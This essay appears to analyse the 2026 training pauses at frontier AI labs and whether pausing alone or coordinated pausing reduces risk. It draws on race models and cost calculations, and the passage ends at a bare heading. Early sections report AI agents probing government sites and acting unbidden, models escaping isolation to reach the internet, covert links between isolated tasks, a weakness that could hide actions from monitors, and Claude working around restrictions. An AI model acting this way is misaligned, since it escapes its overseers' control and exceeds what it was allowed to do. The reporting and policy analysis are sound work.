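OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and, for the first time that year, all internal use of them. The halt became public on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked the halt to those incidents. In one, agents found keys for requesting data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In another, they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI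 later dated the start of the halt to the 20 September escape, five days before the disclosure.

On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. This decision was separate from the training halt and still stood when training resumed.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences during the halt. The models found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its systems, and used these to escape and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

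OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it had not found "a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out a route that was harder to exploit. OpenAI acknowledged that future models might find other gaps, and its training systems still have some of the network connections they need to operate.

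Outsiders had only partly checked OpenAI's defences. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

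The halt had one benefit for people outside OpenAI. Its testing revealed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

### Anthropic's turn

In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. The suspension weakened the case Anthropic had made in August, because the company now treated internet access itself as a hazard, not just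 as something to set up correctly. OpenAI had meanwhile begun training its models on stored copies of web pages, which avoids the danger but cannot show how a model would treat a live website.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to make the weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment.

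Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts were doubtful, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

The same essay disclosed two other holds, which some news reports confused with the first. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

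Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. The rule does not apply to safety, security or alignment research. Amodei called it an experiment and proposed a longer wait for the whole industry.

Most other work continued. Anthropic kept developing its existing models and selling them to customers, and its researchers could still look for better training methods. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Because AI companies compete for a limited supply of researchers, these moves could set Anthropic back more than the delay.

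Amodei considered six weeks substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed on 19 November, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding very roughly $200 billion to the company's value. Nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, because the index compiler MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares.

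Anthropic had also held back an earlier model, Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept it from general release between February and June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. If so, that hold set Anthropic back much more than the November one did.

### Did any restart depend on a probability?

OpenAI and Anthropic published the following grounds for resuming the work they had put on hold.

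| Work on hold | When it resumed | Published basis for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model | By early July | In replays, safeguards caught more bad actions and missed only those judged low in severity |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | After two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
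| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use | 1 October | Confidence that it had "additional safeguards" |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | January at the earliest | Anthropic satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| General release of new Anthropic frontier models | No date given | Better misuse classifiers |

None of these conditions includes a probability of harm or a level of confidence. The figures the companies published for their pauses and new rules, such as 11 days, 30 minutes and 20%, measure time or computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do, but did not say what level of confidence that meant.

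Restarting without quantifying the risk makes some sense when the problem is a known fault, because a lab can repair the fault without first calculating how likely it is to be exploited. OpenAI's repairs in September were mostly to known faults. But a list of repaired faults gives little information about the faults that nobody has found, and those matter most when the next model will be better at finding them.

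The 20 September escape came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. OpenAI could have learned more from the escape if it had had a numerical forecast. Suppose that in late August one reviewer had put the chance of another model reaching the internet within a month at 1 in 1,000, and a second had put it at 1 in 5. The escape would have been 200 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first, giving OpenAI a strong reason to trust the second reviewer more when deciding on the October restart. The statement that new requirements were in place could not be scored this way.

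In September, OpenAI could have set a numerical condition for containment. Its agents could attack its defences repeatedly. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent attempts without an undetected escape would have put the chance of one at no more than 1 in 10,000 per attempt, with 95% confidence. Exame reports that researchers gave the attacking agents code and hints, so a model without that help should succeed less often.

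A lab would have to restart its count of attempts after each repair, because the earlier attempts tested a different system. It would also need a new round of attacks whenever a stronger model became available to carry them out.

Anthropic's delay is harder to express this way, because nobody can stage a realistic theft by a foreign intelligence service 30,000 times. A bound on the chance of losing the weights would have to come mainly from experts' estimates. Even so, Anthropic could have said which attackers its new security had to stop and who would test it. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out that he was wrong.

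### A delay of two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a computer model that measures AI progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). To estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate programming, the forecasters start with how much AI already speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work *u* times as fast with AI as without it, the forecasters estimate how long *u* − 1 takes to double. An engineer who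 is 1.5 times as fast today would be twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two. The forecasters continue the trend until AI can replace the engineers.

As the simulated AI improves, it speeds up the research that produces the next improvement. The forecasters can add a policy, such as a delay to pretraining, and see how far the important dates move. They repeat this under a wide range of assumptions and report the median.

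Anthropic's delay has a small effect because research continues. During the six weeks, staff can still improve their methods with the help of the best existing model, so the postponed run starts from a better position. For example, if the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late would set research back by about 2.5 days (42 × 0.06).

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model if Anthropic applies it to every new AI model, including after AI research is fully automated. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). The total delay can exceed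 14 days because the wait repeats with each new AI model.

These results depend on forecasts that have recently changed a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, largely because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Before this update, even the most bullish of them had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. METR's range for the speed of progress was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The estimate of two to three days is therefore much less precise than it sounds, but the point that research continues during the delay does not depend on the exact dates.

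A short delay to dangerous capabilities also delays the benefits of AI only briefly. On Jones's figures, postponing all AI progress by two and a half days would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 9,000. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of work that made the weights much harder to steal could reduce the danger considerably, even if the next model arrived only three days later.

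### Publicity or real restraint?

Sceptics doubt that Anthropic's delay amounted to much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The company had also already told investors, in a document on 26 October, that it was postponing a pretraining run by more than a month, and had listed this among the risks to its business. A month later, it presented the same decision to the public as an act of responsibility.

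Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computers to post-training anyway. If so, the pause would be an ordinary gap in the schedule.

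The investor document also counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in such documents, so *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post expected an employee to expose the company if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Others noted that Anthropic had moved staff to safety work, which would be an expensive way to get publicity.

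OpenAI's pause met similar doubts in August. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether a voluntary pause would survive commercial pressure, noting that Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause in February. OpenAI also had a reason to pause that was not purely about safety. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would have gone without a pause, though he also considered it a genuine effort. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a good model for other labs because it was meant to allow enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than to last for a fixed period.

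The evidence of real restraint is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI went without its own best models for 11 days, found serious weaknesses during that time and cancelled a release. A company would be unlikely to make these sacrifices for appearances alone. But OpenAI halted training in September only after a model had already got out, whereas Anthropic says it acted before anything went wrong. If that is true, the timing of Anthropic's delay is closer to what a conditional pause requires.

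Outside evaluators could settle part of the argument by confirming when Anthropic starts pretraining and what its computers were doing in the meantime. The company has brought in staff from METR and other organisations and promised them roughly the same access as employees. Mowshowitz warns, however, that the labs have not given evaluators all the access that promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets.

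## Does a careful lab's pause hand the lead to less careful ones?

Even if outside evaluators confirmed that a lab had paused, the pause could make the world less safe by letting a less careful company take the lead. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly for this reason.

### The case against pausing alone

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy that replaced the promise. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research, presumably because much of it needs the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that he saw little sense in making such commitments alone if competitors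 were "blazing ahead".

Many people in the industry call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would rather slow down together than race, but each company gains by racing, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 acknowledging that no lab could realistically slow down by itself.

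Karnofsky told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that too many companies don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If Anthropic held back, he said, they would think "This is awesome!" and find it easier to recruit people who want to win. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he added that some of these companies are not far behind the leaders.

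Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone who shared his fears stopped working on AI capabilities. He expected progress to slow slightly, because the field would lose some talented people, but thought the overall effect would be bad. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company.

Amodei's concern extends to governments. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), an interview with the businessman John Collison, he called stopping the technology "just not possible", partly because America's adversaries would carry on. In November 2026 he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This concern is about power as well as accidents, since a government that built AI safely could still use it to dominate other people.

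### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's level of care is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

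A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If they all take the same care, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its care by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the reduction gains the team *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

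*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by taking risks.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with *μ* = 2, where differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as skipping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
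|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 45% |

*Probability of disaster*

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to take similar risks. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's level of caution equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Real labs are probably closest to the case where skill is public, because they publish results on the same benchmarks.

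There are exceptions. If teams know only their own skill and *μ* is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because only unskilled teams take risks and they are less likely to win against more competitors. At *μ* = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When *μ* and enmity are both low, making every team's skill public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

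The model only partly supports the objection. It shows why a lab needs a lead to be cautious, but it also implies that a lab leaving the race would often reduce the risk. In the example with public skills and an enmity of 1, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 67% to 61%. The objection depends on some labs being more reckless than others by temperament, but the model gives every team the same values.

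A newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute comes closer to Karnofsky's view. As The New Indian Express describes it, two players differ in capability, and losing control of AI may harm them more than winning would benefit them. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops doing this once it considers a catastrophe harmful enough. Cutting off its chip supply does not have the same effect.

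### When does a pause pay?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that whichever company first builds an extremely powerful AI determines how dangerous it is. If a careful lab gets there first, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and if its rival does, the risk is 20%. The rival has a 30% chance of being first. The total risk is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

Now suppose the careful lab could halve its own risk to 5% by pausing, but this would raise the rival's chance of being first to *q*. The total risk would become

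(1 − *q*) × 5% + *q* × 20% = 5% + 15% × *q*.

This is below 13% as long as *q* is below about 53%, so the pause is worthwhile unless it raises the rival's chance by more than 23 percentage points. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | The pause pays if the rival's chance stays below |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| The rival's risk is 50%, not 20% | 38% |
| The rival's risk is 12%, not 20% | 80% |
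| The rival's risk is 10%, the same as the lab's before the pause | 100% |
| The pause lowers the lab's own risk only to 9% | 36% |
| The rival's chance before the pause is 10%, not 30% | 40% |
| The pause also raises the rival's risk from 20% to 25% | 40% |
| The pause also lowers the rival's risk from 20% to 15% | 80% |

The last two rows represent opposite views about how competitors would respond. Anthropic fears that the industry would become more dangerous without its safety research. But a rival that felt less pressure might take more care, as teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model often do when there are fewer of them.

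A pause reduces the total risk, however much ground the lab loses, if the rival is no more dangerous than the lab was before pausing and is not certain to win. A lab that argues against pausing because a rival would take the lead therefore has to believe that it is safer than the rival likely to replace it.

Nobody knows how much a pause would lower a lab's own risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. Now that there is plenty to study, he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk". He gives no figure, and the benefit of six weeks might be much smaller. But a short pause can help a lot when it deals with a specific weakness, as OpenAI's September halt did.

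### How close are the rivals?

A pause hurts a lab more when its rivals are close behind. Amodei noted in November that the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and WPXI reports him as saying that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A careful American lab is therefore much more likely to lose its lead to another American lab than to a Chinese one.

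Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. CAISI believed the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed it holding fairly steady.

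Other measures make China look closer. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months (reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026).

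These findings conflict less than they seem to, because two models can have similar overall scores and still differ greatly on the hardest tasks. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 41 security flaws to exploit. It never achieved full control of the target, while the leading American models did on 20 of the flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

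Estimates based on release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap because American labs often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

Taking the lead may also be harder than catching up. Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier by itself.

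### Do followers need someone to follow?

If followers advance partly by copying the leader, they slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk compares followers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. One way to copy is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also reuse published research, steal secrets, or buy training data that has become cheaper since the leaders used it.

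The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured. The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin and comes partly from experiments with a single DeepSeek model.

On these figures, the consequences of a pause depend on whether American labs delay releases or research. If they trained new models on schedule but released them six months later, Chinese labs would have roughly six months' less material to copy, and the gap might hardly change. If American labs slowed their research, they would lose some of their lead, but ChinaTalk expects them to keep most of it because they have more computing power. Labs would keep their chips while training was paused, and Anthropic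 said in May 2026 that computing power was the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

This reply has some problems. *America First*, an essay that makes a similar argument, acknowledges that Chinese labs have invented several techniques that American labs now use, and that nobody knows how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from copying. The White House has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to a discussion published by CFR, an American foreign policy institute. Smuggled chips would help China catch up even without new American models to imitate.

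American labs are also trying to stop distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that its new defences reduced the data harvested from its models by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If such defences hold, China will fall further behind, but a later American slowdown will slow China less.

The reply is also weaker when one lab pauses than when a whole country does. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI did not, Chinese companies could learn from OpenAI's models instead. OpenAI could also continue without copying Anthropic, since it has its own researchers, chips and frontier models.

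### Are the rivals less careful?

Stelling and colleagues rated AI companies' safety frameworks and gave Anthropic and OpenAI almost the same score, and xAI about half as much. Judging by these scores, it would hardly matter if Anthropic lost the lead to OpenAI, but it might matter more if xAI took it. However, the scores are for written policies, and nobody knows how to convert them into probabilities of catastrophe.

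The record of incidents doesn't clearly show which labs are more careful. KTVU lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that the companies disclosed between July and September 2026. OpenAI's appears to have been the most serious, and Google took the longest to disclose. The companies ran different numbers of tests, and some probably searched their records more thoroughly than others, so a lab that searched harder could seem more dangerous.

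The contrast with some Chinese developers is sharper. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not promised a safety framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from helping the British and American testers develop exploits and carry out cyberattacks. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Moonshot also published K3's weights, so it cannot withdraw the model if someone discovers a new danger.

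Kimi K3 is less capable, however, which limits the harm it can do. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When a careless developer trails by six months, its models mostly pose dangers that the leaders' models already posed. The developer becomes much more dangerous if it moves ahead, because nobody else will have studied the new capabilities.

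The evidence therefore supports the objection more strongly if a pause is long enough for a Chinese lab to take the lead than if it only reorders the top American companies. It does not support Anthropic's assumption that its nearest rival is much less safe. OpenAI adopted stricter rules for training in August 2026, while Anthropic was arguing that a similar pause was unnecessary.

### What rivals did during the 2026 pauses

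The pauses of 2026 were a small test of how competitors respond. No other frontier lab is known to have stopped training because OpenAI did in August. Anthropic publicly declined to follow, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's halt with Meta speeding up. Karnofsky had predicted roughly this response.

But OpenAI remained one of the leaders. In September, after OpenAI's two-week halt and the longer hold on its largest run, Alberto still considered OpenAI and Anthropic the two dominant companies and thought others would struggle to catch them. In November, Anthropic announced its own delay, so any ground it had gained on OpenAI may have been temporary.

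Anthropic's hold on Mythos is a better example of a pause that set a lab back. Amodei thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead because of it, but Anthropic remained one of the two leaders.

Rivals were quicker to copy a less demanding measure. When Amodei promised in September to admit outside evaluators, Altman made the same commitment, and within 48 hours the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed his general proposal. Their support committed them to little, however. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk replied only "Dario is right". Trump rejected the idea, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

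These episodes don't show what would happen during a long pause. OpenAI's halts lasted days or weeks, and a competitor needs longer than that to plan a large training run and buy the chips for it.

### If every lab says the same

Any lab can argue that it must keep going because the others are worse. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira made a version of this criticism. He said that Anthropic's decision to build AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

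Suppose three labs each put their own risk at 10% and the others' at 20%. At most one can be right that it is safer than the other two. Each has an incentive to believe it is the exception, since that belief lets it continue its most profitable work. If all three had a risk of 15%, a pause that made any one of them safer would reduce the total risk, even if that lab fell behind the others. A lab should therefore distrust its own estimates when they support continuing, and let outsiders compare it with its rivals.

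Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's decision has little influence on anyone else's, and that the question "what if everyone did this?" matters less when most others will race anyway. This is a fair reply to people who expect a pause to spread by example, but it doesn't address the possibility that Anthropic has misjudged how much safer it is than other labs.

Karnofsky's description of the other players may also be out of date. He gave the interview in July 2025, and by late 2026 more than a thousand employees and several chief executives had publicly supported slowing down. Some of them may really be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which case shared limits could help. He himself wrote in February that the situation could change.

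### Leading the race also speeds it up

Amodei admits that when a lab stays at the front to make AI safer, "being ahead also accelerates the field", because competitors try to catch up. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices attract talented staff and put pressure on other companies to match them. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He believes this works best for the company in the lead.

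Mowshowitz agrees that such pressure can spread good practices, but objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks the standard it sets is far too low to justify this.

Amodei also says that a lab can have some influence on others without being in first place. If so, Anthropic would lose only part of its influence by falling from first to second. A lab that fell several years behind would have much less to offer ambitious researchers and would probably lose most of its influence.

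### Would anyone take the pause as a warning?

A pause could also change what rivals and governments believe about the danger. Giving up revenue shows more convincingly than words alone that a lab takes a risk seriously. If such a warning lowered the rival's risk in the earlier calculation from 20% to 15%, the pause could be worthwhile even if it set the careful lab back much further.

Karnofsky expects a pause in the grey zone to look like a false alarm, but he accepts that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" could one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics of the time. He objects to promising such a pause in advance.

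The events of 2026 don't settle this question, because the pauses came with unusually clear evidence of danger. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and the break-in probably changed opinion in the industry more than OpenAI's halt did. A pause backed by such evidence is harder to dismiss than one based on an estimate that leaves the danger unclear.

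### How long before the lead is gone?

A short pause may only slightly weaken a lab's position, especially if most research continues. If the careful lab in the earlier example expects to finish seven weeks before its rival, and that forecast has a standard deviation of 13 weeks, the rival has about a 30% chance of finishing first.

If the lab lost three days, roughly the delay that the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic's postponed pretraining, the rival's chance would rise to about 31%. If the lab stopped all progress for six weeks, the rival's chance would rise to about 47%, still below the 53% limit, which it would reach after nearly eight weeks. But if the pause lowered the lab's own risk only from 10% to 9%, the limit would come after about 16 days. If instead the rival's risk were 50%, the limit would come after about 19 days. Karnofsky's objection is strong against a pause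 of several years, which Anthropic's old policy might have required.

The objection that a pause hands the lead to less careful labs is weakest for an experiment that could itself do serious harm, whoever wins the race. If the careful lab has a 10% chance of causing such a disaster and its rival independently has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 28%. If the careful lab lowers its own risk to 5%, this falls to 24%. A rival that took the lead would cancel this benefit only if its own risk also rose from 20% to above 24%.

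The break-ins of 2026 were harms of this kind. The attack on Hugging Face would have done just as much damage if the model had belonged to a more careful company, and OpenAI would have lost little ground in the race by postponing one badly isolated test.

A lab could still claim that it needs to run a particular dangerous test to keep up. It should then be able to say how many weeks a pause would set it back, which rival would benefit, and why that rival is more dangerous, because otherwise it could use competition to excuse almost any risk.

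## Could shared limits remove the cost of pausing alone?

If every frontier lab had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind the others by stopping. In the earlier example, a careful lab had a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. Its rival had a 20% risk and a 30% chance of finishing first, so the total risk was 13%. Suppose both labs pause, each halves its own risk, and their chances of finishing first stay the same. The total risk falls to 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%. If only the careful lab paused, the total would be 9.5%, even if its chance of finishing first stayed at 70%.

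Before more detailed schemes appeared, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. It also proposed an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

### When one model fails, everyone stops

Under *Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a failed test sets off the pause:

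1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
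5. Developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They could not do this if they had published those models' weights, so Alaga and Schuett would bar participants from publishing the weights of frontier models.

The scheme does not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or how alike two models must be to count as similar. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development after finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but it is harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough.

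The consequences of breaking a shared pause depend on how it is set up. If the pause were voluntary, a lab that carried on would face only public criticism. If labs had signed binding agreements, it could be sued for breach of contract. If the law required the pause, a regulator could fine it.

Agreements between labs may also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then tend to pay more for less. Two labs that agreed to withhold new models for six months might violate it, even if they sincerely worried about safety. Alaga and Schuett think a third party, such as an auditor that works with every lab and tells them all when one model fails, could avoid some of the difficulty. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and The New Indian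 Express reports that his plan includes an antitrust waiver. A pause required by law would largely avoid the problem, since labs would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with competitors.

A more basic weakness is that the pause starts only after an evaluation, and evaluations can themselves do harm. The scheme would have done little to prevent the break-ins of 2026, which happened while labs were training or testing their models.

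### Asking for brakes

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI that helps build its own successors, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. The report raised the idea of a conditional pause across labs, with checks that each lab was complying. According to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Clark thought there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to create its successor without human involvement.

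Supporters of an option to pause give up little until someone uses it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" and linked it to Anthropic's upcoming stock market listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the statement began with 1,224 signers and soon had more than 1,300. According to a rough count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, about 10%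 of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this helped the statement attract so many signatures, because people could want the ability to slow down without believing it was time to use it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for instance, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. The Decoder also notes that the signers disagreed with one another. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the labs want the ability to slow down, but weak evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

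The US government's first response was looser still. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and none of its four layers of control sets a point at which a lab must stop.

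### A ceiling on how well a model predicts

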